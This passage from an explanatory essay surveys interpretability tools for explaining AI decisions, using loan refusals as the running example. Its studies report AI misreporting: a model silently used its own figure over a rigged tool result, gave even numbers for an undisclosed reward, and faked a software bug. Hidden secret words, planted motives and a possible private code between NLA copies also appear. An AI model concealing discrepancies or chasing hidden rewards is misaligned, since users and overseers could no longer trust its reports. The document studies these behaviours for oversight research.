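A model can also leave out something it could have written, as another experiment shows. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes on which reasonable people differ, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then made its response begin with the option it normally rejects. Immediately afterwards, the word "BUT" stood out far more on the lens's list than when the response began with the option it prefers. In 88% of cases the model still went on to argue for the rejected option. A bank that makes the decision first and then has a model write the letter is in much the same position as these researchers. The letter will probably be persuasive, and any sign of disagreement may appear only in the activations.

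The link between what a model would say and what it does can also help the bank. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted unfinished tasks with questions such as what the most honest thing to do would be, and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer by appealing to ethical principles. They did not train it to behave differently in the tasks. But when they tested it without interruptions, on cases where an earlier response had faked a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the directions for words such as "ethical" and "truth" raised the score to 0.22.

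Peters objects that AI explanation systems don't regulate themselves. In this case, learning to state a principle did change the model's behavior, but the change came from thousands of training examples, not from giving a reason once.

### What the lens can miss

The lens can only identify concepts that are single tokens. It shows "blackmail" as "black", "photosynthesis" as "phot", and "prompt injection" (text planted to hijack a model) as two separate entries that the reader must connect. A version for longer words uses activations collected just before each of about 12,700 common words. It recovered "blackmail" and "photosynthesis", but sometimes showed the model's final answer too early and missed the steps before it. Much of what matters in a loan decision takes more than a word to express. No token stands for a consideration such as "missed two payments while in hospital".

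The lens also lists words without showing how they are related. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" is easy to interpret because readers already know that spiders have eight legs. If a lender found "debt", "young" and "risk", it couldn't tell whether the model had treated the applicant's youth as a risk, or her debt as normal for someone young. The applicant needs a claim she can dispute, and the lender can't give her one from the list alone.

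The method may account for some of the apparent boundary between states the model can put into words and states it can't. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's list is mostly noise, and the researchers don't know whether those layers hold nothing the model could report or hold something the lens can't read. When they swapped the model's representation of one country for another, it usually answered questions about the capital or language to match the new country, but swaps of small numbers often failed. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a reportable space that the lens maps slightly inaccurately. The averaging that makes the lens reliable could also hide a state that the model can put into words only in unusual circumstances.

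If the lens misses a state, the model may still be able to report it, researchers may be able to describe it with another tool, or it may have no verbal content at all. The method can't distinguish these cases. It gives much better evidence when a word does appear, a swap changes the answer, and a comparable change outside the J-space doesn't.

Anthropic's staff ran all of these experiments on the company's own models. The company has released the code and a demonstration on models with public weights, so others can check the method, though not every result about Claude.

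### Two neuroscientists read the results

The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of human consciousness. According to the theory, specialised systems do most of the brain's work without awareness, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared space that many of those systems can use, including the ones for speech. Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". They have an obvious interest in a result that supports their theory, and they exchanged drafts and ideas for experiments with the team, but they also list where the comparison fails.

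In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly, in an all-or-nothing way that neuroscientists call ignition, and loops of activity then keep it there. A language model has no such loops while it processes a token. The neuroscientists' first draft said that ignition had yet to be shown in the model. The research team then fed the model blends of two country names and found that the early layers tracked the proportions of the blend, while the later layers settled on one country. The neuroscientists also thought 25 concepts was a lot for a workspace, since people can hold only three or four things in mind. Further tests suggested that many of the 25 words are facets of one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the workspace at a time.

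Applying these results to the question of reasons doesn't require deciding whether Claude is conscious. The relevant idea from the theory is that a system can report only what reaches the shared space. Dehaene and Naccache note that people often invent explanations for what happens outside it, and they suspect the same of language models. They cite the earlier finding that a model's account of how it adds has little to do with how it got the result. But they say the connection "isn't yet sufficiently documented". Nobody has shown that the rough estimate and the exact last digit lie outside the J-space, or that this is why the model describes carrying the one.

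One proposed test would check whether the J-space contains a model's confidence, its detection of its own errors, and the boundary between what it knows and what it doesn't. A model with a usable signal of this kind could admit that it doesn't know why it recommended a refusal, as Noah should when he has only a feeling that it will rain.

In the nearest result so far, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence without thinking about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge appeared on the lens's list anyway, and "damn" appeared in 82% of trials. Dehaene and Naccache think this resembles error monitoring. Gurnee and colleagues are more cautious because they haven't shown that the failure caused "damn" to appear. The instruction not to think of something might be enough to produce it.

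## Translating a model's internal states into sentences

The Jacobian lens gives only a list of words, but a refused applicant needs a claim she can dispute. Some researchers have therefore trained language models to take another model's activations as input and describe them in full sentences. Anyone can read these descriptions, but checking whether they are true is much harder.

### Directions and their labels

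The *sparse autoencoder*, an older method, addresses the problem Lucie had when she asked her bank what the number 13,483 showed about her. A single unit in a network often helps to represent many different things, so its output may mean little by itself. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for patterns across many units, which researchers call directions or features. An autoencoder is a network that learns to turn its input into a code and then rebuild the input from that code. A sparse one must rebuild each activation by adding together a few directions from a long list, such as 3 times direction 812 plus half of direction 40,233.

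Training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so the directions have no names. A person or a language model reads the texts in which a direction is most active and labels the direction with what those texts have in common, for example "late payments". Researchers then check how well the label predicts where the direction will be active in other texts. Šekrst and Geld point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a label can pass this check by describing something that merely tends to occur alongside what the direction represents.

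The directions also depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values, and in one large example just 30% of the features matched between training runs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders whose directions were kept at their random starting values were competitive with fully trained ones on four standard measures.

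A direction can be correctly labelled and active without deciding the model's answer, just as a word can appear on the lens's list without deciding it. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tested GPT-2, a small, old model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Fifteen directions responded strongly to particular names, but when Munigety removed all fifteen, the model still got 98% of the sentences right.

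### Asking questions about an activation

An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and add the other model's activations to the oracle's own at those points. A user can then ask, for example, whether the text that produced the activations is positive. They trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The oracles had to answer questions about the instructions the other model had received, make yes-or-no classifications, or give the words just before or after the activation.

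The harder test used models that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. At that accuracy, the oracle is useful only if someone can tell which answers to trust, but Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that it often answers even when its confidence is low.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to measure an oracle's confidence in its answers, using four oracles. Asking the oracle for a number from 0 to 100 was useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher numbers, on average, when it was wrong. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the answers agreed worked better. If the researchers knew the 20 possible words in advance, comparing the probabilities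 the oracle gave them worked better still. This raised one oracle's accuracy from 22% to 59%.

A bank could similarly list possible reasons for its model's refusal and have an oracle score them, but the bank would have to think of the right reason first. Torrielli and colleagues note the same difficulty for an auditor looking for a hidden objective, who doesn't know what to put on the list.

### Natural language autoencoders

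In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA needs no question, and it describes a model's activations in ordinary English rather than as a sparse autoencoder's list of directions. It consists of two altered copies of the model under study.

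1. The researchers run a text through the original model and record its activation at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
2. The first copy, the *verbalizer*, receives this activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
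4. The researchers measure the error. They adjust the reconstructor to reduce it, and reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to a small one.

The error, or loss, is the squared distance between the two activations:

L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

Here h is the original activation, z is the verbalizer's description of it, AR(z) is what the reconstructor makes of that description, and E is the average over many activations and descriptions. To see how good a given loss is, the researchers compare it with the error they would get by ignoring the descriptions and always guessing the average activation, h̄. The result is the *fraction of variance explained*:

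FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

If an activation had only two numbers, 0.6 and 0.8, and the reconstructor produced 0.5 and 0.7, the squared error would be 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Suppose the average error is also 0.02, and always guessing the average activation gives an average error of 0.08. The fraction explained is then 1 − 0.02/0.08 = 0.75.

Unaltered copies of the model can't do this, because the verbalizer has never been trained to read an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore began with a "warm start". They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write down what a model might be thinking about at the end of each, then trained both copies on these guesses. This brought the fraction explained to about 0.3–0.4, and joint training then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

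The loss doesn't require descriptions to be true, or even readable, so the verbalizer could develop a private code that only the reconstructor can use. To discourage this, the researchers penalised the verbalizer for straying too far from the writing style it learned in the warm start. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

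### What the descriptions have revealed

In one test, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own figure. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model registered the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. They confirmed the first part of this account with an attribution graph, which showed that the model drew on both numbers, but more strongly on its own.

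The user got the right answer but would have been wrong about where it came from. A bank could have the same problem if its language model is supposed to pass on a score from a separate system but uses its own estimate instead. A letter that explained the separate system's score would then explain the wrong calculation.

Descriptions can also suggest causes that nobody would have asked about. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian before the user's message mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They later found faulty training data in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not.

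Sometimes the descriptions contain information that the model can't report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess the native language of the writers of English essays. It guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essays under almost all of 32 wordings of the question. A bank might want to know that its model had detected an applicant's native language, even though this wouldn't show that the model had used it. There may be less to uncover in stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the essays alone.

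The same method can help compare two versions of a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's activations before extra training from its activations afterwards and had a verbalizer describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models that had learned to hide one.

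### How often the descriptions are wrong

When the Opus 4.6 verbalizer described activations from a text about Korean historical records, it named a specific chronicle that the text never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for this verbalizer, whose claims were right 64% of the time about a text's theme, 28% about people and other named things, and 24% about details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, while the verbalizer's writing got worse.

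*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement for general readers, is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", but it adds that Anthropic's staff read the descriptions for themes and try to confirm what they find by other methods. Reading for themes has some basis, because claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Themes are less useful to a refused applicant, because one such as "doubts about repayment" would fit nearly every refusal, and the verbalizer is most often wrong about the details she needs.

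These error rates cover only claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. Nobody has a comparable figure for claims about what the model was doing with that input.

The 2026 robustness study tested how much the descriptions depend on the warm start. The researchers trained one NLA for the small model Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way. For a second NLA, they told Claude to write warm-start descriptions in which every statement was false. They then had Claude judge how many of each verbalizer's claims were plausible, meaning true of the text.

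| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Fraction of variance explained after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one's descriptions contained about ten times as many true claims as the other's. With the usual warm start, training made the descriptions less accurate.

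Training did remove some bad material. The researchers ended every warm-start description with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and that sentence disappeared within 100 rounds. A sentence that is the same in every description takes up space without helping the reconstructor. But a false statement can survive if it varies with the activation, because the reconstructor can learn which activations it goes with.

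A small true part of a description may also account for most of the variance it explains. Even Claude's false descriptions nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each normal description, which deals with that last word, still explained 0.67 of the variance.

This was a small, dated model with a fifth of the usual training data, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to Claude. But the comparison with Claude also counts against the variance-explained score, because Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 explained less of the variance (0.61) and made far more true claims.

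An obvious remedy is to penalise false claims during training. Bazzani and Mossing tried this, using a language model to judge the claims. One test text was a notice about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary verbalizer placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The one penalised throughout training described an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is true but uninformative. Applying the penalties only in the last 50 rounds worked better, making the checkable claims substantially more accurate without making the descriptions much vaguer.

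### Finding a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld have a more basic objection, which would apply even if every claim about the input were correct. They imagine a description that says a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from those two words alone. The score doesn't test the claim about softening bad news, which is an account of what the state does. If someone replaced that claim with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction. They compare this to a witness's description that lets the police pick a suspect out of a line-up but doesn't show what he did that night.

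Evidence suggests that a good reconstruction score does not show that the descriptions are good. Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that descriptions were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this as evidence that the cycle was working, but not as evidence that the descriptions were good. Bazzani and Mossing found that after the first 100 rounds of training, descriptions became worse at showing how a model might have solved a maths problem, while reconstruction kept improving.

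Besides using the score, Anthropic's team edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour changed. In one experiment, they gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description showed that it planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrot to cheese in the description, put both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line as they intended, usually with "mouse" or "house". Some of the other lines were garbled.

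The rabbit experiment is weak evidence, because the edit contained the word "mouse" and may simply have made the model more likely to write it. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions mentioned a reward for even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. However, the model's preference for even numbers depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the set-up through Anthropic's public service.

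Šekrst and Geld accept these results but reply that the intervention, not the reconstruction score, tested the description. They add that the edit could have had the same effect whether the state was a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or just a tendency to write even numbers.

Their first reply is right, so a successful edit supports the description that somebody edited but adds little support for the thousands of others from the same verbalizer. A loan applicant mainly needs to know what changed the result, so it matters less to her whether the state is a belief or a representation of the instructions. But it would matter if the state were only a tendency to refuse, because a bank that described this tendency as "concern about her debts" would be presenting the outcome as a reason for itself.

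*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It counts a claim as faithful if it is true of the activation and grounded in it, whether or not it describes what the model goes on to compute, which an applicant also needs to know.

Šekrst and Geld propose that auditors routinely run the editing test. Auditors would separate the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that explains it, edit the explanation, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. They would label any explanation that has not passed the test as a hypothesis.

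Changing the applicant's file and running the model again is a better way to test whether something in the file affected the decision than relying on the descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing used such descriptions to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer, and their improvements to the method didn't make those judgments better. They also cite a study in which several ways of reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

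Hidden motives are harder to check, because there may be nothing in the file to change. In a test by Anthropic, researchers planted a motive in a model, and an automated auditor found it 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. The researchers could mark the auditor's answers because they already knew the motive. Šekrst and Geld point out that nobody has such an answer key for a model in ordinary use, which is where people most want the tool to work.

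### New words for what a model detects

An NLA describes activations in ordinary English, so it may describe a pattern badly if English has no word for it. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that people and machines divide the world into different concepts and need new words to talk about them. Later that year, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, tested a way to teach a model such words.

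A language model represents each token it reads by a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The researchers add a new word with its own embedding and train only this embedding on examples of a concept, such as flattering replies. A user can then put the word in a prompt to control how much the model flatters. The method also worked for incorrect answers, text length and some more complex concepts.

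The researchers then asked the model to define its new words. Its definition of a word for incorrect answers was "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". They tested such definitions by putting them in the prompt and checking whether they had the effect expected from the word. Some definitions passed even though people could see no connection between them and the concept. The researchers call these "machine-only synonyms". Explaining a decision this way is therefore risky, because a definition that works on the model may mean nothing to the applicant.

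People already had words for flattery and wrong answers, so these experiments mostly taught the model human concepts. To name a concept that only a machine has, researchers would first have to collect examples of it. They might gather the retinal photographs that most strongly activate one direction in a network and call those eyes "florric". If a doctor then told a patient that the network predicted heart trouble because her eye was florric, she would learn only that the network had reacted to something.

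The word would begin to explain something if doctors used it to find out more. They could check whether florric eyes are more common among smokers, and whether the prediction changes when someone edits the florric pattern out of a photograph. If the prediction changes, "florric" names a pattern that affects it, and the doctors can investigate why that pattern is associated with heart disease.

Even a bare label could be of some use to someone challenging a decision. If a bank refused an applicant because her account history was "florric", she could look for other people with florric histories who got loans, much as defence lawyers compare jurors. But somebody would first have to learn from examples to recognise a florric history, as chess grandmasters have learned to recognise concepts from a chess-playing network.

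## Explanations that do not rely on words

The word "florric" would mean nothing to a doctor who had never seen a florric eye, so the doctor would learn mostly from the photographs, and perhaps could learn from them alone. People learn a lot from pictures, numbers, examples and practice without anyone describing what they have learned, and a bank or hospital might explain a model in the same way.

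To test whether an explanation without words works, researchers can't rely on people to state what they have learned. They usually ask people to predict the model's output in new cases (*forward simulation*) or to use the explanation for a task, such as catching the model's mistakes. Asking people whether they feel they understand is a poor substitute. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave some people explanations so inaccurate that they predicted a simulated AI's output barely better than by guessing, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how it worked.

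### The same scores from two different rules

A bank can explain a refusal in numbers by scoring how much each factor in the file contributed. Many tools, including the widely used SHAP, base these scores on *Shapley values*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's joint winnings among its players. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) defines a factor's Shapley value as the average difference it makes when added to each possible set of the other factors.

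To explain a refused loan, an analyst starts with a comparison applicant's file and replaces its entries with the refused applicant's, one at a time, noting how the result changes at each step. The change can depend on which entries she has already replaced, so she repeats this in every possible order and averages the changes for each entry.

Suppose two banks each test income and debt. The refused applicant fails both tests, and the comparison applicant passes both. The strict bank approves only people who pass both tests, while the lenient bank approves anyone who passes at least one. The table shows the results, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

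| Entries taken from the refused applicant | Strict bank | Lenient bank |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| Income only | 0 | 1 |
| Debt only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

With two factors there are only two orders, income first or debt first. If v stands for the result in a given row, the Shapley value of income is:

φ(income) = ½ × [v(income only) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(debt only)]

- Strict bank: ½ × (0 − 1) + ½ × (0 − 0) = −½
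- Lenient bank: ½ × (1 − 1) + ½ × (0 − 1) = −½

The calculation for debt gives the same answers, so both banks would tell the applicant that her income and her debts each contributed −½.

The scores are correct. She got 0 and the comparison applicant got 1, and because each bank's rule treats the two factors alike, the scores divide the difference of −1 equally between them. But she has to pass only one test at the lenient bank and both at the strict bank. If she cleared her debts and applied to the strict bank again, it would still refuse her.

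A counterfactual explanation distinguishes the two rules because it starts from her file. If her income rose enough to pass and her debts stayed the same, she would be in the "Debt only" row, where the strict bank refuses and the lenient bank approves. The strict bank would therefore have to tell her that she needed to pass both tests, while the lenient bank could tell her that passing either would have been enough.

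*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) uses the same idea to measure separately how necessary and how sufficient a feature was for a decision, which a Shapley value does not distinguish. To measure how necessary a low income was for a refusal, an analyst changes only the income and counts how often the result flips. To measure how sufficient it was, she keeps the income fixed and varies everything else. If no other change leads to approval, the low income was sufficient. This applicant's income was sufficient but not necessary for the refusal at the strict bank, and necessary but not sufficient at the lenient bank.

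*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) points out that a counterfactual shows only whether a factor changed, and that some of the changes may be unnecessary. The lenient bank could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income, lower debts and a different address, even if the change of address made no difference. The bank can find unnecessary changes by restoring the original values, one at a time and in combination, and rerunning the model each time.

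### Limits that better scores won't remove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem in the two-factor example also affects models as flexible as neural networks. The theorem covers any method that meets two conditions. The method's scores must add up to the difference from the comparison, as −½ and −½ do, and it must score each factor as if it were alone whenever the factors don't interact. SHAP meets both.

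A person using such a scoring method may do no better than guessing whether raising a factor would help or hurt, because infinitely many pairs of models share the same scores but respond differently to the change. A positive score doesn't guarantee that raising the factor would raise the output. A score of zero doesn't guarantee that the factor makes no difference, though Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted scores near zero that way.

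The theorem is about the worst case, so one bank's scores may still point in the right direction, and for a simple points formula they normally will. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets, and a bank can't tell from the scores alone whether they are reliable for its own model. They recommend the more direct method of changing the input many times and running the model each time, and a bank that can do this has less need for the scores.

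*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even exact Shapley values can give weight to a factor that is irrelevant to a prediction and none to a relevant one. One cause can be the way the analyst handles correlated factors. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a version of the calculation that can give weight to a factor the model never uses because that factor is correlated with one it does use. An applicant's postcode might get weight because it tracks her income, for example. Some researchers welcome this because it captures indirect influence, but the applicant would gain nothing by moving house in response.

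Correlated factors also make it hard to rank reasons. Suppose income and savings rise and fall together, so a bank could train two equally accurate models, one relying mostly on income and the other mostly on savings. A ranking that matches the bank's current model will change if retraining produces the other model, while a ranking that never changes will be wrong about one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no complete ranking can avoid this conflict. A bank could avoid the conflict by leaving the two factors unranked, but an American lender that must name its principal reasons might have room for only one of the two in its letter.

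### Heat maps and how to test them

A heat map applies factor scores to the areas of a picture. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tried some "sanity checks" on several ways of making these maps. They compared a trained network's maps with those of a network of the same design whose weights were random. The second network had learned nothing, so its maps should have looked different. For most methods they looked strikingly similar, according to Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*

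Schuster and Boge propose two criteria for a robust explanation. First, a single method should give similar explanations for similar models or cases and different explanations for different ones. Second, methods with the same purpose should agree about the same case and not agree when the cases differ. The maps that barely changed when the weights were random fail the first criterion. The Shapley values in the loan example also fail it, because two banks with different rules gave the applicant the same explanation. Popular methods often fail the second criterion too. In some studies, for example, LIME and SHAP rarely agreed.

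Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistent explanations can still be wrong. Such explanations can also be unhelpful. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used maps that passed the random-weights check. They trained two networks to find signs of disease in chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, on 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, so a warning about individual mistakes would have been useful to doctors.

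In a benchmark at Stanford, the brightest point on the map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined for 57.5% of findings with one network and 38.1% with the other. Radiologists who marked a single point hit the area 88.8% of the time. The team then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest rather than the rest of the image, and checked whether this separated correct flags from false alarms. At the hospital where the first network had trained, this measure had an AUC of 0.484 for that network, no better than chance, while the network's own confidence had an AUC of 0.646.

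Adding the maps to an error detector based on confidence never raised its AUC by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the first network's detector worse. The researchers had calibrated the detector at the original hospital, where more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to accompany mistakes, but in Hanoi these maps tended to accompany correct answers. A doctor who had learned at one hospital which maps to trust could therefore be misled at another.

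### Whether people do better with these aids

Chapagai and colleagues tested a measurement of the maps. A radiologist might notice something that the measurement misses, but experiments with people give only limited reason to hope so.

Baer and colleagues showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a dip. Random wobbles disguised that stretch, but a heat map highlighted all or part of it. After 20 practice rounds that revealed the AI's answer, people predicted its answers for 20 new curves. Those whose maps covered exactly the right stretch were correct 69% of the time. Accuracy was 62.5% when the overlap was 85%, and close to the chance level of 50% when the overlap was 70% or 55%.

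Even with perfect maps, some people learned to predict the AI well while others stayed near chance. Of the 23 who got at least 16 out of 20 right, 12 could state the rule, 9 described a wrong one, and 2 reported no pattern. The other 11 may have learned the rule tacitly from the pictures, or they may just have struggled to describe an abstract curve in a few sentences. The simulated AI never made a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether people would have noticed one.

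*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who trained with uninformative heat maps became worse at predicting an image classifier's decisions than people who had no explanation.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested whether explanations help when the AI is wrong. Participants answered correctly in 33.67% of those cases after seeing the AI's prediction, and adding an explanation did not change that figure. When the AI was right, adding an explanation lowered their accuracy from 64.81% to 62.04%. A language model wrote some of the explanations, so the result covers words as well as pictures and numbers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written explanations increased people's reliance on the AI, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

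Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) found a somewhat better result in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*. They asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help. One group saw factor scores, and another saw a counterfactual with a single value for each feature, such as a floor area of 95 square metres. A third group saw a counterfactual with a range, such as 95 to 110 square metres, and a fourth saw no explanation. Only the group that saw ranges estimated prices significantly better than the group that saw no explanation.

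The three kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly, although the researchers conclude that ranges are clearly superior. When people later had to predict the AI's estimate for a new house, no group did better than the others. The ranges seem to have helped people use a prediction they could see, without teaching them how the AI would behave.

Counterfactuals also have to suit the person who receives them. Software usually looks for the smallest change that would alter the result, but that isn't always the easiest change to make. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 people preferred the nearest counterfactual in only 63.81% of cases. The Court of Justice's suggestion about different data doesn't settle which change a company should report.

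### Similar cases

A bank could also show an applicant how its model treated other people. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which examines whether AI models can stand in for people in studies of explanations, uses this method with census data. Each explanation shows the two people in the training data who most resemble the person in question, along with their true outcomes and the model's predictions for them.

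The bank would show a refused applicant two earlier borrowers like her, whether they repaid, and whether the model had predicted that they would. If the model had predicted that both would default but both repaid, she would have some reason to doubt its prediction about her. Software can find the most similar borrowers by comparing entries in the files, but the network may group people quite differently. The two borrowers could then have little to do with her score. The bank would also have to protect the borrowers' privacy.

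### Four grandmasters

Examples have had their most striking success in chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, without human games to imitate, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that represent chess concepts. They kept a concept only if another AI system could learn it and it contained information that human games lack. For each concept, they chose *prototypes*, which are positions paired with their solutions.

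The researchers then tested four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The players first tried to solve some positions by themselves. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions that involved the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions, although nobody had defined the concepts for them.

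Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and small. With four players, it can't rule out that they simply got used to AlphaZero's style, or that some of them had easier positions the second time. If the result holds, the players learned something from the moves alone that no chess book contained. But they had decades of experience to draw on, and a beginner might learn nothing from the same moves.

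### The search for the retinal cue

Researchers have looked for years for the cue in the retina that lets networks predict a person's sex. Ilanchezian et al. (2021) report that heat maps had tentatively pointed to the optic disc, the blood vessels and the macula, the area responsible for sharp central vision, but that conclusive evidence was lacking. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* found that one network classified 85.4% of healthy eyes correctly, but only 69.4% of eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of the macula. The network therefore probably relied partly on the fovea.

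Delavari and colleagues used pictures mainly to come up with hypotheses. They trained their own network and used software to alter photographs until the network's output for "male" or "female" rose. Photographs altered toward "male" gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels. From these images and from heat maps, the researchers wrote down 14 hypotheses. Measurements of 100 new photographs supported nine of them, and measurements of 400 more supported five of those nine.

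By these measurements, men's retinas have longer vessels than women's, with more branches and junctions, more vessel coverage in one quarter of the retina, and a darker ring around the optic disc. The differences are small. Men had 349 junctions on average and women 333, with a standard deviation of more than 50 in each group, so the number of junctions can't reliably distinguish men's eyes from women's.

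The doctors and non-experts whose accuracy rose to about 66% had about 15 minutes of training. They saw a presentation that described and illustrated the features, then practised on 50 pairs of photographs and got feedback after each. The non-experts did as well as the ophthalmologists. Delavari and colleagues compare this to chick sexing, where the hard part was finding the cue. Everyone received the descriptions, the pictures and the practice, so the study can't show how much people would have learned without the words.

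It is also uncertain whether people learned to see what the network detects. Delavari and colleagues suggest that people may have learned everything the researchers had extracted from the network, because they did about as well as it did. But people and the network could get similar scores by using different cues. The researchers verified that the five features differ between men and women, but this doesn't prove that the network uses them. Their network was also much weaker than the one with an AUC of 0.97. It was trained on 3,306 photographs instead of about 1.8 million, and its AUC was 0.73 at best.

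### What an applicant can dispute

A loan applicant has one case and no answers to learn from, unlike the grandmasters and the eye doctors, who could practise on many cases and find out the right answers. Even with 20 rounds of practice and perfect maps, more than half of the people in Baer and colleagues' experiment made fewer than 16 correct predictions out of 20. Examples and practice are therefore more useful to people who handle hundreds of refusals, such as a bank's analysts, a regulator or a debt adviser.

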